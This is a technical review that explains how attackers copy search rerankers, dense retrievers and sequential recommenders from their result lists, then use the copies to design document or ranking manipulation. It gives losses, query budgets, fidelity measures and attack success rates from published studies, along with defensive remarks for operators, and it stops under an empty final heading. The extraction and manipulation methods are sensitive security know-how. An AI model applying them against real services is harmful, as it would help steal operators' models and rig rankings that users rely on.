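# Copying search and recommendation rankers: surrogate models, ranking manipulation and defences

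## What a ranker reveals and what a copy of it is

A ranker is a model that orders items for one request or one person. Search engines use rankers to sort documents by how well they answer a query, and recommenders use them to sort products, films or songs by how likely a user is to want them next. Operators keep the model and its training data private, but they show its output to every visitor. A visitor who collects enough of that output can train a second model that ranks in much the same way. Researchers call this model extraction. The model under attack is the target ranker, and a model trained on its lists is a copy. A surrogate is any model that an attacker uses in place of the target ranker, including copies and ready-made models.

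### Two kinds of ranker

Text search commonly runs in two stages. A fast first stage retrieves candidates from the whole collection, often with BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. A slower neural model then reads the query together with each candidate and computes a relevance score, which the engine uses to sort the candidates. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) copied such neural rerankers in *Order-Disorder*. On their main dataset, MS MARCO, a public collection of real Bing queries, BM25 retrieves 1,000 passages per query and the neural model reorders them. The copy covers only the second stage, so BM25 must still retrieve a passage tuned against the copy before the reranker can score it.

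A sequential recommender takes the items a user has clicked, watched or bought, in chronological order, and predicts the next one. It scores every item in the catalogue, and the operator shows the user the k highest-scoring items, called the top-k list. Studies usually test NARM, a recurrent network, and two transformers, SASRec and BERT4Rec. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) extended extraction to these systems and used all three models.

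### What an attacker sees, and why anyone copies

An attacker with black-box access sees a model's outputs but not its weights, scores or training data. In search, the attacker types a query and gets back an ordered list of passages, including their text. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the model's design or scoring function, though they allow that a small part of the training data might leak.

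With a recommender, the attacker has to supply an interaction history. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who acts only through clicks, can look up every item's title and category, and gets back 100 recommended items without probabilities. Yue and colleagues withhold even item popularity from the attacker, and call their setting data-free because the attacker has none of the real training data. In their main experiments, they assume that the attacker knows the target ranker's model type, but they later relax this assumption.

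Papers limit the attacker to a query budget, but one unit of that budget can cover many requests. Yue and colleagues allow 5,000 units, each a complete user history. They record a new list after each item they add to a history, and on the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M a history runs to 200 items, so the budget can amount to about a million lists. For an operator whose rate limits count single requests, the million is the relevant figure.

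Lists of 100 are also probably longer than what most users see. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give the examples of 20 documents for a search engine and five items for a recommender. Operators can also change the length of the list.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for copying a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working substitute without paying for the data and training, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy to practise on. RAND's undated guide *Model Extraction* compares such copies to "training ranges", where attackers look for weaknesses before attacking the original. The most obvious person to want a copy of a ranker is a seller. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for scoring the risks of attacks on machine learning, works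 through the case of a seller who reconstructs a shopping platform's ranking model to design product pictures that rank higher.

### Where extraction comes from

Model copying began with classifiers, which assign each input to a category. Lowd and Meek showed how to recover a linear classifier from its yes-or-no answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, then attacked commercial services that returned a precise confidence value with each category. For a logistic regression with d inputs, each confidence value gives one equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the whole model. They trained models in their own accounts, then copied one on Amazon's service with 650 queries and a decision tree on BigML with 1,150. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested. Copying still worked when they hid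 the confidence values, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

### What an ordered list teaches

A ranked list without scores reveals more than a category label alone but less than a full set of confidence values. If passage A stands above passage B, the target ranker gave A the higher score for that query, and this comparison is a training example. A list of k results contains k(k−1)/2 such comparisons, which is 45 for 10 results, 406 for 29, and 4,950 for 100. Liu and colleagues used lists of 29 in one of their set-ups because that yields about 400 pairs per query.

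In a list of ten, the nine comparisons between neighbours imply the other 36, so the pairs are not independent. An attacker who knows the catalogue can also use the items missing from the list. The dataset from the games platform Steam has 13,046 items, so a top-100 list places each of 100 items above each of 12,946 others, which gives nearly 1.3 million further comparisons. This works less well in search, where an outsider cannot tell a passage that the reranker put low from one that the first stage never retrieved. No list shows the margin between two items, so a near tie looks the same as a wide gap.

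Distillation turns these lists into a copy. Developers invented it to compress models. They run a large teacher model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a smaller student model to reproduce them. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces how attackers adapted the technique to models they could only query. Many providers forbid customers to distil their models, as *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes, so whether distillation counts as compression or extraction depends partly on whether the provider permits it.

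Someone copying a ranker also has less information than a developer distilling their own model. The developer has the teacher's probabilities, and can train the student to reproduce the gaps between its choices, such as a second choice close behind the first and a third far back. Someone copying a ranker has only the order, and usually has to invent the inputs too. Most published attacks train directly on comparisons of which item ranks above which. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, instead make up plausible scores from the positions, so that a list A, B, C might become a training target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These scores are based on an assumption about how quickly users' attention falls off down a list, so even a copy that fits them perfectly has not recovered the target ranker's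 own scores.

### Why an attack on a copy can work on the original

An attack designed on a surrogate transfers if it also succeeds on the target ranker. The attacker holds the surrogate's weights, so they can calculate how each small change to a document or a user history would move the score of whatever they want to promote. They keep the changes that help most and check the result on the surrogate before trying it on the target ranker. It may fail there, because it works only to the extent that both models respond to the same features of the input. Training the surrogate on the target ranker's lists tends to make those responses more alike. Jagielski and colleagues therefore argue that a closer copy makes more attacks transfer.

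Liu and colleagues partly tested whether an attack works better when it is designed on a copy of its target. They took passages from the very bottom of the 1,000 candidates for a query and put a trigger, a six-word text, in front of each. When the target was MiniLM, a compact transformer reranker, triggers designed on a copy of MiniLM lifted 10.2% of these passages into its top 50. Triggers designed on a copy of a different reranker, BERT-Large, lifted 3.8%, and those designed on a similar model that they had trained on public data and never fitted to any target's lists lifted 2.4%. Copying the right model therefore helped a good deal. The advantage was much smaller when BERT-Large was the target, with triggers from its own copy lifting 14.4% and those from the MiniLM copy 13.2%. Two targets are too few to show how much a closer copy helps.

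### Measuring how good the rankings are

Some measures compare a ranking with the truth, meaning human relevance judgements in search or the user's actual next choice in recommendation.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first relevant result for each query. If that result is at rank r, the query scores 1/r, and MRR is the average score across queries. Three queries whose first relevant results are at ranks 1, 2 and 4 score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so their MRR is 0.58. In MRR@10, a query scores 0 if its first relevant result is below rank 10.

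Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) uses all the results and allows for degrees of relevance. Each result contributes its relevance grade divided by log₂(position + 1), so the first result counts in full and the third counts half. Three results with grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, contribute 3, 0 and 1, a total of 4. NDCG divides this by the total for the best possible order (3, 2, 0), which is 4.26, to give 0.94.

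Recommenders are commonly measured by hit ratio, the share of test users whose real next item appears among the first k. This is the same as recall@k here, because each user has a single right answer. Yue and colleagues rank the right item against 100 randomly drawn others instead of the whole catalogue, which makes a high score easier to get. Random guessing would put the right item in the top ten about 10% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% against all 13,046 Steam items. A recall@10 of 0.85 in their results is therefore a good score on an easier test.

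### Measuring how close the copy is

Other measures compare the copy only with the target ranker, not with the ground truth. The simplest is agreement@k, the share of items that two top-k lists have in common. Suppose the target ranker returns A, B, C, D, E and a copy returns B, A, C, F, G. They share A, B and C, so agreement@5 is 0.6. Agreement@k doesn't account for order, so a copy that returns E, D, C, B, A would score 1.0 even though its ranking is reversed.

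Order therefore needs its own measure. Older rank correlations such as Kendall's tau cannot handle lists that share only some of their items, which is the normal situation with truncated results. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for this purpose. It computes the agreement at depth 1, at depth 2 and so on, and takes a weighted sum:

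RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the agreement between the first items alone, A₂ the agreement between the first two, and p, the persistence, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weights fall. A small p concentrates the measure on the top of the list. With p = 0.7 the two copies come out like this:

| Depth | Weight | Agreement of B A C F G with A B C D E | Agreement of E D C B A with A B C D E |
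|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.832 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The reversed list now scores much lower. Identical lists would score 0.83 over these five depths, and the remaining 0.17 depends on unseen ranks. Webber and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds for that unseen part, as well as a point estimate. Most papers report the point estimate.

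The value of p and the handling of ties affect how to read a published RBO. Liu and colleagues calculate theirs over 1,000 results with p = 0.7, but at that setting the first ten depths carry 97% of the weight, so the figure almost entirely describes the top ten. Ties also matter to an operator who compares two of their own rankers. Corsi and Urbano found tied scores in 77% of the search runs they examined from a public evaluation series, and showed that breaking the ties by document number makes two rankings look more alike than they are.

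### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues call the two goals behind these measures accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. The two would be the same if the target were perfect, but no ranker is. The extreme case of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy matches the target on every possible input.

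In Yue and colleagues' Steam results, the more accurate of two copies agreed less with the target ranker, a NARM model with a recall@10 of 0.848. They trained one copy on histories of randomly chosen items and the other on histories built by following the target's own suggestions. The random-history copy had a recall@10 of 0.849 and an agreement@10 of 0.642, while the other had 0.806 and 0.722. Someone who wanted to steal the ranker would choose the more accurate copy, but someone planning to manipulate its rankings would probably want the one that agreed more. With BERT4Rec as the target, the random-history copy came within a point of the original's recall but put the same item first only 20% of the time. The same gap appears in search, where Liu and colleagues' copy of MiniLM had an MRR@10 of 0.899 against the original's 0.901 but shared 77% of its top ten.

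The 77% agreement should be judged against the highest agreement attainable. Liu and colleagues report that two of their own rerankers, which differed only in their random training seed, shared just 75.3% of their top tens. In their notes on the same table, however, they describe that figure as a comparison with BERT-Large, so it is safer to treat it as a rough guide. If the figure holds, the copy was about as close to MiniLM as two training runs of the same model are to each other. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar limit for image classifiers. Even with the target's exact training set, copies matched it on only about 93.4% of ordinary test images. Operators can estimate the limit for their own system by retraining it with a new seed and measuring how often the two versions agree. They should judge any copy against that number instead of 100%.

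Fidelity also depends on the inputs. The image copies matched their target on 93.4% of ordinary pictures but on only 67.1% of pictures that the researchers had altered to cause errors. A manipulator submits altered inputs, so high agreement on ordinary queries may overstate how useful a copy is for rehearsing an attack. Fidelity figures should also be reported with the query budget. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls the two inseparable, since the same method with more queries will often give a closer copy.

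## Copying a search ranker from its result lists

To copy a search ranker, an attacker gathers queries, submits them to the target ranker and saves the result lists. They use each list to make triples of a query, a passage and a lower-ranked passage. A model trained on these triples learns to score the first passage above the second. Because it scores passages one at a time, it can then rank any set of them. The attacker can check the copy by measuring how closely its rankings agree with the target's on new queries.

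The published experiments on rerankers used queries from public collections of real searches. Liu and colleagues used the 6,980 development queries of MS MARCO, and *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the test queries of the same collection. This favours the attacker, because the target rankers were trained on similar queries. Someone copying the search engine of a shop or a law library would have to guess what its users type, and none of these experiments used guessed queries.

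### Choosing the triples

A long result list contains far more pairs than an attacker needs, so the attacker has to choose which ones to train the copy on. Two neighbouring results near the top are hard to tell apart, so their order helps the copy learn the finer distinctions the target makes. A top result paired with one from rank 800 is usually less useful, because any reasonably good ranker already orders them correctly.

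Liu and colleagues varied this mix. For each query, they took every pair among the top N passages, then added pairs between those N and m passages drawn at random from the rest of the ranking. The totals in the paper fit the formula N(N−1)/2 + N×m. For example, the top 15 with 19 random passages gives 105 + 285 = 390 pairs, and the top 29 with none gives 406. They tried N at 15, 20, 25 and 29, adjusting m to keep about 400 pairs per query, then repeated all four with about 1,000 pairs.

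The extra passages may be hard to get outside a laboratory. The researchers had the full ranking of 1,000 candidates, but a public search engine may stop showing results long before that. The version that uses only the top 29 passages needs just three pages of ten results.

### Two losses

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Both published losses for this task depend on the copy's lead, which is its score for the higher-ranked passage minus its score for the lower-ranked one. Wu and colleagues used the hinge loss:

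loss = max(0, 1 − lead)

Liu and colleagues used a pairwise cross-entropy. Their copy, a BERT model, gives each passage two numbers instead of one, and the loss applies a softmax to the difference between the two passages' numbers. If a passage's score is the gap between its two numbers, this simplifies to:

loss = log(1 + e^(−lead))

They also fed in every triple a second time, with the passages swapped and the label reversed. The swapped triple produces the same loss in this formula, so it adds no information about the target ranker.

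| Copy's lead | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The hinge loss for a pair is zero once the copy scores the two items in the right order by a margin of 1, while cross-entropy keeps pushing their scores apart, though more and more weakly.

The two attacks differ more in the pairs they use. Wu and colleagues adapted pseudo-relevance feedback, an old search technique that assumes a system's own top results are relevant. They label the top k documents in a list relevant and the rest irrelevant, and pair only relevant documents with irrelevant ones. In their experiments k was 1 and the lists had 100 documents, so each list gave only the 99 pairs that include the first result, out of a possible 4,950. The copy learns which document the target ranker puts first, but not how it orders the other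 99. They chose k = 1 because nearly every MS MARCO query has a single document marked as relevant. That makes sense for training a good ranker, but it discards most of the information the list gives about the target.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, combined the hinge loss with the fuller set of pairs, using all 406 pairs from the top 29 results. Like Liu and colleagues, they started from an ordinary BERT-base model and copied the public MiniLM reranker. They reached an agreement@10 of 73.1%. Liu and colleagues' nearest equivalent, which used cross-entropy, also with 406 pairs per query, reached 73.0%. The similar scores suggest that the shape of the loss matters little, though the comparison is not controlled because the two teams trained and tested on different queries.

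### How close the copies came

Liu and colleagues copied two target rankers, MiniLM and BERT-Large, using BERT-base for every copy. They compared three starting points. The first was plain BERT, pretrained on English text but not trained to rank. The second was BERT after some training on MS MARCO's relevance labels, as if part of the target's training data had leaked. The third was BERT after training on Natural Questions, a public set of Google queries matched with Wikipedia passages, which any attacker can download. They then trained each model on the target's result lists.

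They measured agreement on 43 queries from a 2019 evaluation campaign. These are the agreement@10 figures for MiniLM with about 400 pairs per query:

| Passages used per query | Plain BERT | MS MARCO first | Natural Questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 + 19 others | 71.9% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Top 20 + 10 others | 72.8% | 77.2% | 76.0% |
| Top 25 + 4 others | 72.3% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Top 29 | 73.0% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

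Training the surrogate on ranking data before copying the target improved it by about three points on average, and Natural Questions worked as well for this as the kind of data the target was trained on. An attacker therefore gains little from leaked training data. Sampling depth made no consistent difference.

Small gaps in this table mean very little. The 43 top-ten lists contain 430 places in total, so 77.2% and 77.0% differ by a single passage. The paper gives two figures, 72.8% and 70.9%, for what appears to be the same plain-BERT copy. Because the researchers compared 24 versions on the same 43 queries, the best version probably looks slightly better than it is.

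Liu and colleagues' introduction gives an MRR@10 of 0.899 and an overlap of 77.2%, but these figures come from different copies. The copy that started from Natural Questions had an MRR@10 of 0.899 and shared 77.0% of MiniLM's top-ten results. The copy that started from MS MARCO had an MRR@10 of 0.884 and shared 77.2%. The mix-up hardly changes the result here, but the two measures need to come from one model because copies with the same MRR@10 can differ in overlap. Another copy, which started from plain BERT, also had an MRR@10 of 0.899 but shared only 73.0% of MiniLM's top-ten results.

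Liu and colleagues recommend 400 pairs per query over 1,000 because the larger set made the copies less accurate. On MS MARCO, accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons, but agreement with the target ranker rose in eight, including all four that started from plain BERT. Their advice therefore suits someone who wants an accurate ranker, but more pairs might be better for making a copy that matches the target. The extra pairs require no extra queries if the deeper results are visible.

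The copies also performed well as rankers. The best ones, trained on MiniLM's rankings, had an MRR@10 of 0.899 on the 43 queries, compared with 0.871 for a BERT-base model trained on human relevance labels. Their quality varied more on unfamiliar text. On a collection of tweets, where MiniLM had an average precision of 47.5, the copy first trained on Natural Questions scored 45.2. The one that started from plain BERT scored 41.3, no better than BM25's 41.4. An attacker who skips the preliminary training can therefore get a copy that works well only on queries like those it was trained on.

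BERT-Large was harder to copy than MiniLM. Agreement@10 was 66.1% when the copy started from plain BERT, 72.1% when it had first been trained on MS MARCO, and 71.3% when it had first been trained on Natural Questions. This is surprising because BERT-Large is a bigger version of the model used for the copies, while MiniLM differs from that model in design and training. MiniLM was the better ranker, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the target's quality affects agreement more than its resemblance to the copy.

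They also compared each copy with the target it had not learned from. MiniLM's own copy matched 77.0% of MiniLM's top-ten results, 8.6 points more than the 68.4% matched by the copy of BERT-Large. BERT-Large's own copy matched 71.3% of BERT-Large's top-ten results, only 2.7 points more than the 68.6% matched by the copy of MiniLM. The trigger results in the previous section followed the same pattern. This is consistent with the idea that more attacks transfer when the copy is closer, but with only two targets the pattern could be due to chance.

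### What the 75.3% measures

Liu and colleagues describe their reference value of 75.3% both as the agreement between two random seeds of one reranker and as a comparison with BERT-Large.

The table lists the 75.3% figure beside the BERT reranker trained on MS MARCO labels, which was used as a starting point. If the figure measures this model's agreement with BERT-Large on top-ten places, then a model that had never seen BERT-Large's result lists matched it more closely than the best copy, which reached 72.1%. Copying BERT-Large would then not have given the attacker closer agreement than training on public data. This is possible, since BERT-Large had also learned from MS MARCO.

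It is unclear from the paper which reading is right. If the figure compares seeds, the copies are about as good as copies can be. If it compares the model with BERT-Large, much of the agreement comes from shared public training data, and limiting queries would not remove it. Operators can check this for their own system by measuring how closely an off-the-shelf ranker already agrees with it.

Liu and colleagues also used an identical model to copy their BERT reranker, training it on the reranker's triples, and this gives a clearer upper reference. The two models shared 77.7% of their top tens, barely more than MiniLM and its copy, but their rank-biased overlap was much higher, at 0.847 against 0.661. The copy of MiniLM was nearly as good as this best case at finding the right ten passages, but much worse at putting them in the right order.

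### What a smaller query budget costs

Chen and colleagues tested how much fidelity depends on the number of queries. They copied MiniLM once with the lists for all 6,837 queries in MS MARCO's evaluation set and once with the lists for 200 of them. Each list gave 406 pairs, so the first copy was trained on about 2.78 million triples and the second on 81,200. (A sentence in their appendix gives these totals in the wrong order.) They trained a third surrogate on 3.72 million triples from Natural Questions, without querying MiniLM.

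They then used each surrogate to promote documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th. The lower half of the table gives the percentage that reached the top ten for each of four methods of altering a document.

| | 6,837 queries | 200 queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement@10 with MiniLM | 73.1% | 41.0% | 27.3% |
| Rank-biased overlap with MiniLM | 0.662 | 0.312 | 0.376 |
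| MRR@10 (MiniLM: 0.395) | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.210 |
| Liu and colleagues' triggers | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT (inserted tokens) | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| PRADA (synonyms) | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| IDEM (an inserted sentence) | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

Cutting the number of queries by a factor of 34 reduced the copy's agreement with MiniLM, the target, from 73.1% to 41.0%. The copy made with fewer queries was still closer to MiniLM than simple word matching was, since BM25 on its own shares 22.8% of MiniLM's top-ten results.

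The loss in attack success depended on the method. Success fell from 30.6% to 8.5% for Triggers and from 81.3% to 33.2% for Brittle-BERT, which inserts whatever tokens raise the surrogate's score most. It fell much less for IDEM, Chen and colleagues' own method, which has a language model write sentences that connect the document to the query and uses the surrogate only to help choose among them. A low query budget therefore offers less protection against an attacker who uses the surrogate only to help choose among candidate sentences.

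Brittle-BERT and PRADA did better with the surrogate that had never queried MiniLM than with the 200-query copy, possibly because the copy matched MiniLM less closely in the first few ranks. The copy scored lower on rank-biased overlap, which puts most of its weight on those ranks, and did no better on this measure than BM25 at 0.315. It shared more of MiniLM's top ten, so Agreement@10 alone would have made it look like the better practice target.

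The small copy was probably weaker than it needed to be. Chen and colleagues started it from plain BERT and ran through its triples twice in batches of 16, for about 10,000 training steps, compared with about 347,000 for the large copy. They did not try training on Natural Questions first and then on the 200 lists. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, and it would need no more queries. The 41.0% is the result of one simple recipe and probably not the most that a copy could achieve with 200 queries. The study also measured nothing between 200 and 6,837 queries, so an operator cannot tell from it at what point a cap would begin to matter.

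In these budgets, one query means one result list down to the required depth, which is 29 results for Chen and colleagues. If a site shows ten results per page, each of their lists takes three page requests, so their large copy needs 20,511 requests and their small one 600. Wu and colleagues' lists of 100 results would take ten requests each.

The queries used to train the copy may also be only part of the traffic an attack needs. In PRADA, the attacker queries the target ranker again after each trial synonym and keeps the word only if the document has risen. This can take up to 50 checks per document, or 20 for a short passage. Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries with nine documents each, so the full-document test alone could require up to 90,000 checks. On a live search engine, the attacker would also have to wait for the engine to index each edited version.

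### When the target ranker changes

A copy can fall out of date when documents are added or removed, or when the operator retrains the ranker. In *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the *Order-Disorder* team) studied how an attacker might keep a copy current. They train the first copy in much the same way as Wu and colleagues. When the target ranker changes, they collect new lists from it and train the existing copy for one more epoch (a single pass over the new data) instead of starting again.

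They simulated three kinds of change, each over four rounds. In the first, the target ranker began with 60% of the documents and received another 10% each round. In the second, they removed a random 10% of documents and retrained the target. In the third, the operator defended the ranker by flagging any document that had risen by more than 20 places as suspicious and training the ranker to treat it as irrelevant.

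The attacker tried to raise each document's rank for 20 related queries at once. The table gives the percentage of MS MARCO documents that rose for all 20, measured after the final round. The first method uses the updated copy to design a trigger, while the second puts words from the queries at the top of the document and uses no copy.

| Setting | Trigger designed on the copy | Query words, no copy |
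|---|---|---|
| No change | 48.6% | 33.9% |
| Documents added | 37.7% | 31.0% |
| Documents removed | 66.2% | 53.5% |
| Suspicious documents penalised | 19.8% | 9.3% |

Most of the changes in the attacks' success have little to do with the copy. Removing documents helped both the trigger attack, which uses the copy, and the query-word method, which doesn't, probably because a document with fewer competitors rises more easily. The query-word method therefore serves as a rough baseline for effects unrelated to the copy. When the team added documents, the trigger attack lost about 22% of its success and the query-word method about 9%, which might mean that the updated copy had lagged behind the ranker. However, the success of a synonym attack that used the same copy rose slightly, from 40.1% to 40.9%. Penalising suspicious documents hurt both methods most, but the trigger attack kept more of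 its success because it could adapt each round.

Routine changes to the collection therefore did not stop an attacker who kept updating the copy. The study does not report agreement after the updates or compare the updated copy with a stale one, so the benefit of the extra epoch is unknown. The number of new lists each update takes also matters to an operator, because it determines whether an attacker can keep updating under a rate limit.

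For the unchanging target, the copy had an MRR@10 of 0.354, against the target's 0.386. When the copy itself was attacked, 49.8% of documents rose for all 20 queries, compared with 48.6% on the target. Nearly everything that worked on the copy also worked on the target, even though the copy was a somewhat worse ranker.

### Copying a dense retriever

These copies all imitate a reranker, but many search systems now use a neural model for the first stage as well. A dense retriever converts every document into a vector in advance, converts each query when it arrives, and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Unlike a reranker, it never processes the query and a document together. Attackers have reason to copy it too, because a document that isn't retrieved never reaches the reranker.

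In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) copied such a retriever inside a retrieval-augmented generation system, which finds documents for a language model to use in writing an answer. These systems usually retrieve only a few documents, and the attacker in this study sees ten per query. Those ten provide little information about which other documents the retriever came close to returning.

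The researchers get around this by submitting each of the ten documents as a new query. That brings back up to 100 more documents, many of them on neighbouring subjects. For each original query they then draw three groups of examples:

- positives, from the original top ten;
- hard negatives, from the documents that the second round of searches returned;
- random negatives, from the results of unrelated queries.

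A document's absence from the list is more informative with a dense retriever than with a reranker, because the retriever compares the query with the whole collection. If a document is known to be in the collection but missing from the top ten, the retriever must have scored it lower than those ten. However, the second round of searches can return some of the original ten, which would make misleading negatives.

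The copy has two BERT-base encoders, one for queries and one for documents. Instead of separate pairs, it learns from all three groups at once, with a contrastive loss known as InfoNCE:

loss = −log(P / (P + H + R))

P, H and R are the total similarities between the query and the positives, the hard negatives and the random negatives. The similarity of one document to the query is e^(v·w/τ), where v·w is the dot product of their vectors and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. If P is 6, H is 3 and R is 1, the positives have 60% of the total, which training tries to increase, and the loss is 0.51. The loss doesn't depend on the order within the top ten, so the copy learns which documents the retriever would return but is not trained directly on how it would order them.

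Each training query takes 11 requests, one for the original search and ten for the documents sent back as queries. A copy trained on as many queries as Chen and colleagues' large one would need 75,207 requests. Ten of every 11 would be whole documents or passages, which ordinary users rarely type into a search box.

Wei and colleagues tested the copy by using it to design an attack that moves documents from outside the top results into them. They compared this with the same attack designed on the real retriever. On MS MARCO's full documents, the attack designed on the copy brought 35.2% of the target documents into the top ten, compared with 38.8% for the one designed on the real retriever. For the top 100, the figures were 74.3% and 77.1%. On short passages, where the top 100 was the stricter test, they were 32.7% and 34.5%. In each test, the attack designed on the copy succeeded more than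 90% as often as the one designed on the real retriever.

This result shows that the copy of the retriever was useful, but not how closely it matched the original. Part of the attack is to take a document that the system already returns for related searches and paste it onto the document being promoted, which can help even if the copy is poor. In the main full-document test, pasting alone put 15.8% of documents into the top ten, compared with 36.1% when the attack also used the copy to choose synonyms. The copy therefore contributed a good deal, but an attack could succeed about as often with the copy as with the original even if the two retrievers returned different top tens.

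## Copying a recommender without its training data

Someone copying a search ranker can use queries from a public collection, because any search engine accepts ordinary text. A sequential recommender takes a history of item numbers, which are specific to its platform. A list of films can't be used to query a games shop's recommender, and even two film services number their catalogues differently. Attackers who copy image or text classifiers can often use substitute data on similar subjects. Yue and colleagues found no such substitute for recommenders, so they had to generate artificial histories.

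A recommender's copy also starts with less knowledge than the search copies in the previous section, which all began as BERT, a model already pretrained on English text. It has to learn a vector for every item in the catalogue using only the target ranker's lists, and it learns little about items that rarely appear in those lists or in the attacker's histories. The attacker therefore needs histories that resemble real use but also cover the catalogue. These aims conflict, and most work since 2021 has tried to reconcile them.

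### Random and autoregressive histories

Yue and colleagues tried two ways of inventing a history. For a random history, they drew every item uniformly from the catalogue. For an autoregressive history, they drew only the first item that way, then repeatedly submitted the history to the target ranker and added an item from the 100 recommendations it returned. With both methods, they saved the target's top 100 after each new item. The histories ran to 200 items for MovieLens-1M, and to 50 for Steam and for Beauty, a dataset of Amazon reviews of beauty products.

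The autoregressive method is based on how language models generate text. A model trained to predict the next word can produce text like its training data. Sequential recommenders are mostly trained to predict the next item, so following their suggestions should produce histories like those of real users. Yue and colleagues' plots show that these histories are closer to the real data than random ones are. An attacker can write random histories in advance, but autoregressive ones take longer to collect because the attacker has to wait for each list of recommendations before choosing the next item.

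The copy then trains on the beginnings of each history as well as the full history. A history of 50 items gives 49 training examples, each paired with the list the target returned at that point.

### The distillation loss

The loss has two parts. One trains the copy to match the order of the target's list, and the other trains it to match which items are on it. The copy's scores for the listed items, in the target's order, are s₁, s₂, …. For each of the k listed items, the attacker also draws a random item from the catalogue, and the copy's scores for these random items are n₁, n₂, ….

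loss = average of max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + average of max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂)

The first average runs over the k − 1 pairs of neighbouring items and the second over all k listed items. Both parts are hinge losses like the one for search rankers, with margins λ₁ and λ₂ in place of 1. Yue and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1.0 for Steam.

Suppose the target lists three items, which the copy scores 2.0, 2.4 and 1.0, and the random items score 1.5, 0.2 and 0.9.

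| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First listed item over second | 2.4 − 2.0 + 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second over third | 1.0 − 2.4 + 0.5 | 0 |
| First over its random item | 1.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second over its random item | 0.2 − 2.4 + 1.0 | 0 |
| Third over its random item | 0.9 − 1.0 + 1.0 | 0.9 |

The order part is 0.9/2 = 0.45 and the membership part is 1.4/3 = 0.467, so the loss is 0.917. The copy has put the first two items in the wrong order, which adds 0.9 to the order sum. The third item scores only 0.1 higher than its random item, so it adds 0.9 to the membership sum.

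For a list of 100 items, the order part of the loss reaches zero only if the copy's scores fall by at least 0.5 at every step, or 49.5 from top to bottom. The target may have scored many of those items almost equally, so the loss can push the copy's scores further apart than the attacker has evidence for.

### How close the copies came

Yue and colleagues used 5,000 histories to make copies of the same model type as their targets. On average, the copies' recall@10 was about 94.5% of the original's, again on the easier test with 100 random items. Mean recall was almost the same for random histories (0.686) and autoregressive ones (0.683).

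Agreement with the target differed much more. Autoregressive histories averaged an agreement@10 of 0.574, against 0.452 for random ones. Each cell in this table gives the random result first.

| Dataset | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.605 / 0.747 | 0.516 / 0.662 | 0.488 / 0.593 |
| Steam | 0.642 / 0.722 | 0.556 / 0.702 | 0.490 / 0.667 |
| Beauty | 0.511 / 0.425 | 0.213 / 0.357 | 0.043 / 0.291 |

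Agreement, unlike recall, seems to be measured over the whole catalogue. One copy's agreement was only 0.043 (4.3%), while two unrelated rankings of 101 items would share about 10% of their top tens by chance.

Random histories work as well as they do because the target still returns real recommendations for them. Yue and colleagues suggest that the copy learns mainly from the last item in each history, since the target's list reflects what people tend to choose after that item even when the earlier items are random. This is enough for the copy to recommend well, but less useful for reproducing how the target weighs a whole history.

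### What a budget of 5,000 hides

The budget counts whole histories, so 5,000 histories can mean about a million lists for MovieLens-1M. For Steam and Beauty, where histories have 50 items, 5,000 histories mean 250,000 lists.

The attacker requests nearly as many lists as the target had clicks or ratings to learn from. MovieLens-1M holds about a million user interactions and Beauty about 354,000. On a live service, each history would presumably also need its own account or session. An operator would find this attack much easier to notice than 5,000 queries from one busy customer in a day.

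Yue and colleagues argue that autoregressive histories are hard to detect because they resemble normal behaviour. The choice of items in these histories may look normal, but a history of 50 items is nearly four times the average length on Steam and more than five times the average on Beauty.

They also varied the number of histories and found that agreement rose quickly at first, then levelled off. An attacker who needs only a rough copy could therefore use far fewer than 5,000 histories.

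### Sparse data and large catalogues

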